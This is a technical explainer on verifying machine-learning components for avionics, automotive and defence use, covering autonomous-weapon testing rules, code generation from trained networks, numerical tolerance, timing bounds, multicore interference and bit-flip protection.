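The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive's testing rules apply to both:

- Hardware and software must go through rigorous verification and realistic tests, including repeated cyber tests and an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour.
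- If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust according to its design requirements and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its autonomy algorithms on new data.
- After the first operational tests, any change needs enough verification and testing to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features.
- The service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests.

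Tests must also include an adversary who adapts. The directive's definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as coding errors. A car maker can describe the fog in which its network must work, but an enemy who learns how a weapon's network recognises a tank will look for ways to defeat it. This is one reason the directive requires rapid reprogramming, even though evidence gathered on the old network is weaker support for a retrained one.

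The directive describes changes in terms of operating states, such as searching or tracking, and a matrix of the permitted transitions between them. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. Retraining can alter which objects a network recognises without adding a state or a transition. The general rule on changes still applies to retraining, but what counts as "appropriate" testing is a matter of judgement.

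Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The first review checks that test plans exist, and the second checks the results, including whether engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules.

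A weapon's classification therefore determines how many senior officials examine the evidence. Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive contains no accuracy figure or minimum number of tests. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It doesn't require anyone to publish test results or review outcomes, so the public can learn what the Pentagon must ask about a weapon's network, but usually not how well the network performed.

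## How is it shown that the embedded code computes the trained function?

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy in the training framework, on a workstation, but the product contains a translation of that model. If the translation changes the model's outputs, the accuracy figures don't describe the installed program. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move to the operational environment.

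*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) describes two extreme ways to meet this requirement. The developer can repeat every accuracy test on the target computer, or can reverse-engineer the training framework and reproduce its arithmetic exactly. The second takes a great deal of work and applies to only one version of the framework. Most developers look for a method between these extremes, which lets the numerical results differ slightly if someone shows that the difference is too small to matter.

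### From the training framework to the binary

Suppose developers train the cruise adviser's network in Keras, a machine learning framework. They first export it to an exchange format, such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) or NNEF, a format from the industry consortium Khronos. An ONNX file contains the weights and a graph whose nodes are operators, such as matrix multiplication. The exporter has to translate Keras operations into equivalent ONNX operators, and it can make mistakes. The operators also change between versions. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 149 additions and 217 updates over 18 versions of the operator set, so the exporter and the program that reads the file have to use the same version.

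Optimisation tools then simplify the graph, for example by merging two successive multiplications by constants into one. This preserves the algebra but can change the rounding. If the target has little memory, developers may also store the weights with fewer digits. A code generator turns the graph into C and sets the order of the additions and the approximations for functions such as tanh. Finally, the compiler selects the processor instructions. Some processors can multiply and add in one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, and some keep more digits in their registers than in memory.

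Valot and colleagues sort these choices into four levels of description:

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The formulas, in exact arithmetic | Number format, behaviour when a result doesn't fit |
| SL1 | Also the number format and the behaviour on overflow | Order of operations, approximations for functions such as tanh |
| SL2 | Also every elementary operation, in order | Rounding mode, extra digits in registers, combined instructions |
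| SL3 | Also the hardware that performs each operation | Nothing: the outputs agree bit for bit |

A model running in Keras has definite behaviour at SL3, but an ONNX file describes it only at about SL0. Exporting the model therefore discards details that the code generator and compiler later fill in, perhaps differently. In experiments by Valot and colleagues, the code generators could not read the exported files until engineers modified them, and each modification is another translation to check.

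The order of operations matters because computers round after each one. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits, and near 100,000,000 the neighbouring values are 8 apart. Adding 1 therefore changes nothing:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1.$$

The adviser's scaled inputs are never this unequal, so reordering a sum would normally change only the last digits. Those digits can still matter when software uses the results to make a choice. If two flight levels score 0.5000001 and 0.5000000, a different order of additions could reverse their ranking.

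### One weighted sum in 8 bits

Quantisation, which replaces floating-point numbers with small integers, usually causes much larger differences. The node in the earlier example has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.4, so for a fuel load of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.8, the exact sum is 0.6.

A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127. Let 127 stand for the largest weight, 2, and for the largest input, 1. The arithmetic then goes as follows:

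1. The weight 2 becomes 127. The weight −1 becomes −63.5, which has to be rounded, say to −64.
2. The inputs 0.9 and 0.8 become 114 and 102.
3. Each unit in the product of a weight and an input is worth (2/127) × (1/127), or about 0.000124. In these units the bias is −3,226.
4. The integer sum is 127 × 114 − 64 × 102 − 3,226 = 4,724, which is worth about 0.586.

The error is 0.014. If the tool rounds −63.5 up to −63 instead, the result is 0.598. Both rounding rules are common, so two tools that quantise to 8 bits can give results that differ by 0.012 on a single node. Storing the result in 8 bits for the next layer adds another rounding error.

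The sum needs more than 8 bits. Each product can be as large as 16,129, so three products can overflow a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. As long as nothing overflows, integer addition is exact and the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. A quantised network can therefore be easier to reproduce on another computer, even if it differs more from the trained network.

### How ACETONE writes the C code

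*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) introduced a code generator for avionics. It turns a frozen feed-forward network (one whose data flow in one direction, without loops) into C code that preserves the model's meaning and has a running time that engineers can bound.

*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version of ACETONE works. A parser reads the network from an ONNX file or one of three other formats and records each layer's operation and the layers that supply its inputs. A scheduler orders the layers so that each comes after those that supply its inputs. The generator then fills in a C template for each layer in that order. The output is one inference function in which each layer writes to a fixed-size array and the next layer reads from it. A reviewer can match each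 block of C to a layer of the network, but tracing the code any further would require explaining the weights.

The 2021 prototype was simpler still. ETR's *Session des doctorants* (2021), the proceedings of a French real-time systems event, describes 93 lines of C that stayed the same for every fully connected network, while a script wrote the layer sizes and weights into separate files as constants. A team could review those lines once and reuse the result.

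The developers considered proving that the C code preserved the model's meaning. They chose code review and a large test campaign instead, because DO-178C accepts this kind of evidence. They generated code for 100 network architectures, ran 1,000 inputs through each and compared the outputs with those from Keras. They also tried versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Some of the largest differences were:

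| Network | Number format | Largest difference from Keras |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers of 512 nodes, ReLU | 64-bit floating point | 0 |
| 8 layers of 64 nodes, tanh | 64-bit floating point | 0.0000000000000002 |
| Layers of varying width, sigmoid | 32-bit floating point | 0.00000006 |
| Layers of varying width, ReLU | Integer | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, layers of 50 nodes, ReLU | 32-bit floating point | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, layers narrowing from 128 nodes, ReLU | 32-bit floating point | 0.0046 |

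The tiny differences for tanh and sigmoid arise because Python and C use different mathematics libraries. The developers could not explain the 0.0046 difference. Keras2C, an unrelated generator, differed from Keras by almost exactly the same amount on that network, so the cause is probably something the two generators share, such as the exported weights or Keras's own arithmetic. Comparing outputs can reveal a discrepancy like this without showing which step produced it. ONERA's public code repository, *ACETONE*, includes a comparison command and test data, so users can repeat the 1,000-input check on their own computers.

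### What predictable code costs in speed

The ACETONE prototype generated slower code than Keras2C. On the two ACAS Xu networks, its code took 0.80 and 0.37 milliseconds on average, while Keras2C's took 0.032 and 0.020. The paper in the ETR proceedings calls Keras2C "slightly better", but these averages make it 25 and 18 times faster. The developers warn that their timing method was unreliable. ACETONE's program for the larger network was smaller, at 160 kilobytes against 679. Keras2C also needed dynamic memory for large networks and used library functions that the timing analysis could not handle.

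Later versions closed much of the gap. In the slides *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (2023), De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues report that treating convolution as a matrix multiplication cut the measured time by 50% on average. Dividing the matrices into blocks that fit the processor's caches, and using vector instructions that process several numbers at once, cut it by 98%. The team wrote the vector code directly instead of relying on compiler optimisation, which would have made the binary harder to trace to the source. The slides describe ACETONE as competitive with Keras2C and microTVM but give no figures for that comparison.

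In *A Predictable SIMD Library for GEMM Routines*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2024) found that making a matrix library predictable enough for engineers to calculate its memory accesses in advance reduced its performance by only 2.54% on average.

Spreading a network over several processor cores has helped less so far. On four cores, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues measured an 8% gain for an image network based on GoogleNet, because two early layers that their method does not divide took up most of the running time. The part of the network with parallel branches ran 31% faster. The generated code also needs 24 shared variables to pass data between four cores, and someone has to verify this exchange too.

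### AIDGE and emx-onnx-cgen

AIDGE is a French open-source platform that covers more of the chain, from training or importing a network to optimising it and generating code. In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (2024), Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues aim to make every operation repeatable, including those that use random numbers, and to keep the same identifier for each layer from the model to the source code. The paper was written at an early stage of the project and doesn't test whether the generated code matches the model.

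Aidge's *Benchmarks* compares 32-bit and 8-bit versions of several networks on small processors, including a microcontroller with one megabyte of working memory. It describes the accuracy of the quantised versions as close to the original. To find the fastest version, users can also choose among several kernels, or alternative routines for the same operator. Each kernel is different code, so a developer who changes the kernel has to repeat the comparison with the trained model.

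The German company emmtrix released a narrower tool, emx-onnx-cgen, in February 2026. According to emmtrix's *New Open-Source Release* (2026), it compiles an ONNX file into plain C that uses no dynamic memory, operating system or external runtime, with memory layout and control flow fixed at compile time. That makes the output easy to link statically and to review. The company also describes code generation as "bitwise-stable", meaning that the same model always produces the same C file. This helps with configuration control but doesn't guarantee that the C code computes the same numbers as the training framework.

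emmtrix checks the generated code against ONNX Runtime, the standard program for executing ONNX files. This can expose a mistake in the generator, but not a mistake in the export from Keras to ONNX, because both programs would then run the same wrong model. Developers still need a comparison with the original. They need another if they use emmtrix's separate tools to optimise the C code for a particular processor.

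ACETONE or emx-onnx-cgen would probably be enough for the cruise adviser. AIDGE offers more to a team that has to fit an image network into a small memory, but the team then has more transformations to justify.

### An operator with two meanings

A code generator can only be correct relative to a definition of each operator, and some definitions leave room for more than one answer. Suppose a filter adds three neighbouring numbers and then moves two places along. The input is 1, 2, 3, 4, and the specification says to pad it with zeros so that the output has two numbers. One zero is enough, but it can go at either end:

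- With the zero at the end, the filter adds 1 + 2 + 3 and 3 + 4 + 0, which gives 6 and 7.
- With the zero at the start, it adds 0 + 1 + 2 and 2 + 3 + 4, which gives 3 and 9.

Training frameworks differ in how they pad, as the developers of ACETONE found. If the specification omits where the zero goes, a reviewer can't call either program wrong. Testers can't write the expected result either, unless they copy it from one of the programs, and then the test no longer checks the code against a requirement. This is why requirements must be unambiguous under DO-178C.

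Valot and colleagues find that ONNX sometimes lacks critical details of this kind and doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 127 + 1 might stay at 127 or wrap round to −128. ONNX also leaves some freedom by design. Its specification allows a program that has no implementation of a function to execute the simpler operators that define it, so two compliant programs can round differently.

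A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing a restricted version of the ONNX format for safety-related systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA, according to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*. The group describes each operator in words, in mathematics and through examples, and states any restrictions on the operator's inputs. Jenn presented the group's objectives and first results in *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 design conference.

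Formal verification depends on the same definitions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a language for stating properties to prove about a network, takes the meaning of the operators from the ONNX version specified in the model file. If the verification program is given models that use different versions, it should report an error. Otherwise, it could prove a property of a function that the embedded code doesn't compute.

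### Qualifying the generator

Under DO-330, the aviation standard for tools, a developer can qualify a code generator and then rely on its output without fully checking it. The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the DAL of the generated software: TQL-1 for DAL A, TQL-2 for B, TQL-3 for C and TQL-4 for D. A developer who checks the generated code in the normal way doesn't need to qualify the tool. For a small network whose C code is a few loops and a table of weights, checking the code is probably less work than qualifying the tool.

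The C generator in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, is qualified at TQL-1. Valot and colleagues used SCADE for a helicopter weight estimator because the open-source generators they considered did not support its LSTM layers. But they first had to rebuild the network by hand as a SCADE model. The generator's qualification supports the claim that the C code matches the SCADE model, but does not cover whether the engineers copied the network correctly.

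The same limit applies to any qualified generator, since the exporter runs before it and the compiler runs after it. Neither emmtrix's announcement nor ONERA's repository mentions a DO-330 qualification for their tools, so an avionics developer should plan to verify the generated code.

### Comparing outputs within a tolerance

Testers can check the whole chain at once by giving the trained model and the embedded code the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Car engineers call this a back-to-back test. dSPACE, a German supplier of development tools, recommends it right after code generation, particularly for a quantised model.

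The difficult part is to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Valot and colleagues derive the tolerance from the accuracy requirement. Let *f* be the true value, $\hat f_1$ the trained model's answer and $\hat f_2$ the embedded code's answer. For every input,

$$|\hat f_2 - f| \le |\hat f_2 - \hat f_1| + |\hat f_1 - f|.$$

If the embedded code's output never differs from the trained model's by more than *ε*, the code's mean absolute error can exceed the model's by at most *ε*. The weight estimator has a mean absolute error of 0.053 in Keras, and the requirement allows up to 0.07, so the translation may add at most 0.017. The team repeated this calculation for other accuracy measures and used the smallest margin.

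They applied the method to the weight estimator, using 4,288 test samples, and to a smaller network that calculates loads on an aircraft, using 2,000. The table shows the largest difference from Keras.

| Number format | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load model (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, generated C | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
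| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The generated C ran on an NXP T1042, a processor for embedded systems. ACETONE and another generator, onnx2c, gave results for the load model that matched to one digit. Code using the shorter number formats ran only on an Intel server, so those results show the effect of the format but not of the target computer. The paper also counts two results as failures against a limit of 0.015 but prints them as 0.01, perhaps because it rounded them.

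One of the formulas is too generous. The limit of 0.008 comes from R², a measure of how much of the variation in the true values the model explains, which depends on squared errors. Valot and colleagues calculate its margin from the model's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. Rounding could make both kinds worse at once, so a guarantee has to use the mean absolute error (MAE):

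$$\mathrm{MSE}_2 \le \mathrm{MSE}_1 + 2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{MAE}_1 + \varepsilon^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. With the published figures, this lowers the limit for the weight estimator to about 0.003. The 32-bit code still passes by a factor of several thousand, but 16-bit floating point becomes a borderline case.

The comparison covers only the inputs that testers tried. EASA's concept paper limits this verification to the test set, which Valot and colleagues think may be neither sufficient nor appropriate. Test data represent normal operation, whereas overflow and poor approximations tend to appear at extreme values. Unlike accuracy tests, the comparison doesn't need labelled examples, so testers can generate as many extra inputs as they like, including extreme ones.

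### Proving equivalence or a bound

A proof can cover every input. For the 8-bit node, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Rounding changes each input by at most 1/254, the weight of −1 by 0.0079 and the bias by 0.00003, while the weight of 2 stays exact. For any inputs between 0 and 1, the error in the sum is therefore at most

$$\frac{2}{254} + \frac{1.008}{254} + 0.0079 + 0.00003 \approx 0.020.$$

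The example above had an error of 0.014, and the error can't exceed 0.020 for any input. ReLU can't increase the error, but the next layer multiplies it by that layer's weights, so a simple bound like this soon becomes too loose for a deep network.

Researchers in the SONNX group have proved that C code implements an operator's definition. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code accompanying a 2026 paper, specifies each operator twice in Why3, a program-verification tool. The abstract version defines the operator mathematically, and the concrete version works on arrays as a C program would. Automatic provers show that the concrete version implements the abstract one, and Why3 then extracts C code from the concrete version. The example network is a logistic regression, a very small model. According to Critical Software, a companion paper proves that a concrete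 procedure for executing an ONNX graph is deterministic and correct.

A manufacturer might not fly this code, because optimised code is likely to be faster. Critical Software suggests using it as a trusted reference for testing optimised versions. This would give testers expected results that don't come from another unverified program. But the proofs start from the ONNX definition, so they don't cover errors in the export from Keras.

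*TorchLean* (2026) avoids some of these gaps by defining the network once in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, and using that definition for specification, execution and verification. The proof does not cover the fast numerical routines, whose behaviour has to be assumed or checked separately. An aircraft program would also use such routines, compiled for its own processor, and they would still need testing there.

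### Why the final comparison comes after integration

The drafters of ED-324 leave part of this comparison until after integration, and a small example shows why. Suppose conventional software on one processor scales the adviser's inputs and the network runs on another, and each team may introduce errors of up to 0.01. For the node with weights 2 and −1, the combined error can reach

$$2 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04,$$

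although both items pass their tests. A cruder mistake can also escape. If the scaling software sends fuel load followed by temperature and the network expects the reverse, each item can satisfy its own requirements and the adviser will still give nonsense.

The comparison therefore has to run from raw sensor values to the component's final output. Engineers feed the same values to the installed component and to the trained model with its original scaling code. Valot and colleagues note that in avionics, verification normally takes place on the target hardware unless the applicant can justify results from another environment. Bit-for-bit agreement between the two environments would be one such justification, but they consider it a hard constraint on development.

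Item tests are still useful for finding the cause of a mismatch, and dSPACE recommends early back-to-back tests in addition to tests on the car's own hardware. If the adviser's network and scaling code are in one program, the final comparison adds little work because the item and the component are almost the same. The comparison is much more important for a camera function with separate image-processing software, an accelerator and a network.

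## Can running time and hardware faults be bounded?

The cruise adviser has 50 milliseconds in each cycle to produce a recommendation, and a correct one that arrives late may be as useless as a wrong one. Engineers can time the program on the target computer, but the longest time they observe isn't necessarily the longest possible. To establish an upper bound, they must analyse the executable, because the compiler determines which instructions the processor runs.

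### From the executable to a time bound

*Execution Time Analysis for Industrial Control Applications* (2014) describes static timing analysis, which estimates running time without running the program. It has three main steps:

1. The analyst's tool divides the program into blocks of instructions that contain no branches, and determines how the program can move from one block to another. Every loop needs a maximum number of repetitions.
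2. The tool calculates the longest time that each block can take. This requires a model of the processor's pipeline, in which successive instructions overlap, and of its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data.
3. A solver finds the most expensive path through the blocks.

If block *i* takes at most $c_i$ cycles and runs $x_i$ times, the bound is

$$\max \sum_i c_i x_i,$$

where the solver may choose any counts $x_i$ that the branches and loop limits allow.

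The running time of a fixed feed-forward network is relatively easy to bound. The adviser's loops depend only on the layer sizes, whereas an optimisation routine may repeat until its answer stops improving. The network always performs 5 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 = 5,300 multiplications. If each multiplication and its addition take 8 cycles, the total is 42,400 cycles. The program branches on the input only according to whether each of the 150 ReLU nodes is active. If an active node takes two cycles longer than an inactive one, the inputs can change the total by at most 300 cycles, or less than 1%.

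Memory access times add more uncertainty. The weights and biases take up 21,804 bytes, which fill 341 cache lines of 64 bytes. If fetching a line from main memory takes 100 cycles, loading them all once takes 34,100 cycles. But if the tool can't determine which addresses the program reads, it must count every weight read as a cache miss, and 5,300 misses take 530,000 cycles. The bound then rises from about 77,000 cycles to 572,000. At 100 MHz that is 5.7 milliseconds instead of 0.8, which is still fast enough for the adviser.

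*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) warns that floating-point calculations can make timing analysis inaccurate. In its case study, the controller of a small racing car has to respond every 100 milliseconds, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic would have left no guarantee of meeting that deadline.

### A bound of 2.25 times the measured time

In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues analysed a network that removes background noise from speech. The network has about 3 million parameters and keeps information from earlier sound frames, but each call processes one frame, so its loops still run a fixed number of times. They ran it on Patmos, a research processor designed for timing analysis.

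The tool's bound was 64,397,198 cycles (0.80 seconds at 80 MHz), and the measured time was 28,584,720 cycles (0.36 seconds). The tool had no address for any of the 1,740,457 data accesses, so it could not guarantee any cache hits, and it assigned 57% of the bound to data-cache misses. More precise address information could therefore tighten the bound considerably. Before the team replaced floating-point arithmetic with integers and lookup tables, the network took about 12.1 billion cycles on an emulator, over 400 times the measured time above.

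Cerioli and colleagues conclude that the network meets its deadline, which is hard to reconcile with these times. The input format suggests that a new frame arrives every 256 sound samples, or every 16 milliseconds at a common speech rate of 16,000 samples per second. Even the measured time would then be more than 20 times that interval. The experiment shows that engineers can bound the running time of a network this size, but the processor appears too slow to meet the deadline.

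The 2014 survey reports errors below 10% for simple processors and larger errors for complex ones. Sometimes no model of the chosen processor exists. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues wanted bounds for code from the ACETONE generator on a Texas Instruments chip, but their analysis tool didn't support that chip. They calculated the bounds for a different ARM processor instead, so they couldn't compare the bounds with the measured times.

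### When other cores use the same memory

All of this assumes that the program has the memory to itself. On a multicore processor, a program on one core can delay a program on another even if they exchange no data. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues saw this when four cores loaded a network's input at the same time, which took 3.34 million cycles, compared with 975,000 on a single core. Their bounds allow for interference only through a general safety margin.

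EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) tells applicants how to deal with this, and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is its US counterpart. The EASA document applies if at least two cores are active and any software on the processor, or the hardware itself, is DAL A, B or C. The adviser is DAL D, so on its own it would be outside the document's scope. If the adviser shared a processor with a DAL B program, the document would apply, because the adviser could delay that program.

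The applicant has to identify the interference channels, which are the features of the processor through which programs could affect each other, and verify the chosen remedies. How it may then determine worst-case execution times depends on the platform:

- With robust partitioning, no program can exceed its share of time or other resources, whatever the other cores are doing. The applicant may determine each program's time separately.
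- Without it, the applicant may do so only for programs that it has protected from interference. For the rest, it needs an analysis, confirmed by a test on the target with all the software running.

If nothing on the processor is above DAL C and the safety analysis doesn't require robust partitioning, the applicant may skip the interference analysis but must then test everything together. The document also assumes that each program stays on the core it was assigned at start-up.

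Finding interference channels is harder than listing the parts that cores share. In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) modelled a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer. Their analysis flagged the shared cache, bus and main memory, as expected, but also each core's private cache. On this chip, anything in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core pushes data out of the shared cache, the private copy is lost too. One of their remedies is a fixed configuration that prevents programs that interfere heavily with each other from running at the same time.

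*PairSight* (2026), a study of networks sharing a graphics processor (GPU), gives a simple formula for the delay:

$$T \approx T_{\text{compute}} + N_{\text{miss}}\,(L_{\text{base}} + Q_{\text{shared}}).$$

$N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number of accesses to the shared cache and memory, $L_{\text{base}}$ is the normal delay for each, and $Q_{\text{shared}}$ is the extra wait that other programs cause. Dividing the GPU's cores between two programs doesn't remove this wait, because the programs still share the path to memory.

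*Ripple* (2026) gives figures for GB10, a chip whose CPU and GPU share memory. GPU traffic raised the mean delay of a CPU memory access from 126.1 to 283.7 nanoseconds, so $Q_{\text{shared}}$ was about 158. For the adviser's 341 cache lines, that adds 0.05 milliseconds. An image network with 10 million 32-bit weights fills 625,000 lines, and if each access had to wait for the previous one, the extra delay would be about 98 milliseconds. These results use average delays, so neither is a bound, but the extra delay is clearly much smaller for small networks.

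### Why graphics processors are harder

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports timings for network code on an NVIDIA GPU. The code had no if-then-else branches and no loops whose length depended on the data, so any variation came from the hardware. Over ten runs, the first layer took between 322,688 and 326,656 nanoseconds, a variation of about 1%. The complete network took between 16 and 54 milliseconds, a much wider variation that timing the first layer alone would not have revealed.

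Sharing a GPU makes running time harder to bound. Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti (2024), in *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU*, ran a network on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer. One copy completed 113 inferences per second, but when two copies ran together, each completed 49. The GPU kept switching between them, and each switch required saving one program's state and refilling the caches for the other. GPU routines occasionally took up to 1,200 times their fastest time, though fewer than 0.5% were slowed more than tenfold.

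Lesage and colleagues then made the programs take turns. In their best results, this reduced the worst slowdown to about 200 times, close to the network's when it ran alone, but it also cut each copy's speed by roughly half, to 25 or 26 inferences per second.

Developers can't easily analyse such delays because manufacturers keep the scheduling secret. In an appendix to the report by Cima and colleagues, the avionics company Daedalean explains why it prefers field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the developer configures, to GPUs. It could not get enough information from GPU makers even after signing their confidentiality agreements. One AMD chip depends on about 650 kilobytes of secret microcode, which controls scheduling, power and other functions. Two chips sold as the same product may also differ in timing, because manufacturers disable faulty regions, which changes the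 routes data takes.

Libraries add another source of variation. Many contain several versions of each numerical routine, time them when the program runs, and select the fastest, a practice called kernel tuning. The same program could therefore use different code each time it starts, with different running times and rounding. Developers can select the routines before delivery, but the selection then suits only one hardware configuration, and people can rarely review the generated code.

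Daedalean considers compliance with EASA's AMC 20-193 hard but not infeasible. It notes that neighbouring GPU cores usually perform the same steps on different data, which simplifies timing analysis, and that an embedded product needs only a few routines. AMC 20-193 exempts some graphics processors that work under another core's control, but not those that share memory with that core, as the Jetson's does.

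### What a certified accelerator stack covers

Car makers can buy accelerator software with a safety certificate. NVIDIA's stack combines the DriveOS operating system; CUDA, which runs general calculations on the GPU; and TensorRT, which turns a trained network into an optimised program called an engine.

| Product | Assessment under ISO 26262 | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| DriveOS 5.2 | Certified to ASIL B | Operating system, including CUDA libraries and TensorRT |
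| DriveOS 6.0 | Certified to ASIL D | Operating system; NVIDIA's development process has a certificate too |
| Orin chip | Judged to meet ASIL D for systematic faults, ASIL B for random ones | Hardware |
| Halos Core, the successor to DriveOS | Described as ASIL D compliant | Operating system, with safety-certified support for CUDA and TensorRT |

The German assessor TÜV SÜD issued both certificates. Burke announced the first in *Safe Travels*, and NVIDIA lists the second in a product brief. NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* gives the chip's result, and Self Driving Cars 360 describes Halos Core. TechInsights' *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Gathers Momentum* (2026) reported in March that the Halos system was moving toward production.

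Orin has separate ratings for systematic faults, which are design errors, and random faults, which are failures such as flipped bits. Under ISO 26262, the hardware should prevent or detect at least 90% of dangerous single faults at ASIL B and 99% at ASIL D. Orin is rated only ASIL B for random faults, so a network performing an ASIL D function on it needs additional protection from elsewhere in the system.

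NVIDIA supplies the TensorRT safety runtime only for the safety version of the QNX operating system. Developers on other systems use an uncertified "proxy" runtime, so they have to repeat their final tests on the certified one. According to NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x*, TensorRT now checks a network's suitability for the safety runtime only when building the engine.

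NVIDIA's *TensorRT 10.4.0* lists five kinds of error that the safety runtime can report while the engine runs. Two occur when a calculation receives an infinite value or "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined operation. The other three are reads outside an array, writes outside an array, and conflicting writes to the same location. None of these errors shows that the network missed a pedestrian or answered late. The certificate doesn't cover what the network has learned. NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, whose accreditation lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 separately.

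Vulkan SC, Khronos's safety-critical version of its programming interface for GPUs, requires developers to compile their GPU programs before delivery and reserve memory in advance. This removes two sources of variation in running time, but following the specification doesn't yield a time bound. An assessor would also still have to examine each manufacturer's driver, because Vulkan SC is a specification.

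### One flipped bit

A stray particle or a failing memory cell can change a 0 to a 1 while the program runs. An error in a weight lasts until someone reloads the file. An error in an activation, the output of a node, usually affects only one answer. An error in an instruction could skip a layer or crash the program.

A 32-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a number *e*, and 23 fraction bits that form a number *f* between 0 and 1. Its value is normally

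$$(-1)^s \times (1+f) \times 2^{e-127}.$$

The first weight of the node in the earlier examples is 2, for which the exponent *e* is 128, or 10000000 in binary, and *f* is 0. The node's correct output is 0.6 for a fuel load of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.8.

| Flipped bit | New weight | Node's output |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 2.0000002 | 0.6000002 |
| Highest fraction bit | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 4 | 2.4 |
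| Second-highest exponent bit | $2^{65}$, about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ | About $3.3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 | 0 |
| Sign bit | −2 | 0 |

The last two errors are hard to notice because 0 is an ordinary output. The node's other weight, −1, has the exponent 01111111. Flipping the exponent's highest bit gives minus infinity, which ReLU also turns into 0.

Of the 32 possible bit flips in the weight of 2, 16 change the output by more than 0.01. In the 8-bit version of the node, all 8 possible flips change the output by more than 0.01, but none changes the sum by more than about 1.8. *SANAI* (2026) gives the general rule that flipping bit *j* of an integer weight changes it by $2^j$. Quantisation therefore prevents the enormous errors and leaves fewer bits to flip.

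### Fault injection and protection

In fault injection, testers deliberately flip bits and count the wrong outputs. The adviser's parameters contain 174,432 bits, so testers could flip each one for 1,000 inputs in about 174 million runs. A large image network would require an impractical number of runs, so testers have to use a sample.

*TreeFI* (2026) improves the sampling by accounting for the value whose bit is flipped. As the weights of 2 and −1 show, flipping the same bit can produce zero or infinity, depending on the original value. The method groups values for which flips have similar effects and concentrates injections on the groups that most affect the failure rate. On ResNet8, a network small enough for testers to try every flip in its activations, it estimated the failure rate more accurately than other sampling methods.

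*SANAI* tests a form of error correction that stores its check data inside the network's own weights. In ResNet-18, a classifier of small photographs, the most harmful bit flips were concentrated in 1% of the weights. Protecting the layers that contain them, about a quarter of the model, kept accuracy at 95.0% when 6% of the bits flipped, a far higher rate than occasional particles would cause. But the test assumes that errors hit only the protected layers and not the weights that hold the check data, which may not be true of real faults.

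The 16 harmful flips in the weight of 2 can also be used to compare common protections in a simple way. The range limit is based on the node's sum, which must lie between −1.4 and 1.6 when both inputs are between 0 and 1.

| Protection | Harmful flips in the weight | Faults in activations or instructions | Cost for the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated checksum over the weights | Detects all 16, at the next check | Misses them | 4 bytes, plus reading all 21,804 bytes at each check |
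| Error-correcting memory | Corrects all 16 | Corrects single flips in memory, but not errors inside the processor | Typically 8 extra bits for every 64, and suitable hardware |
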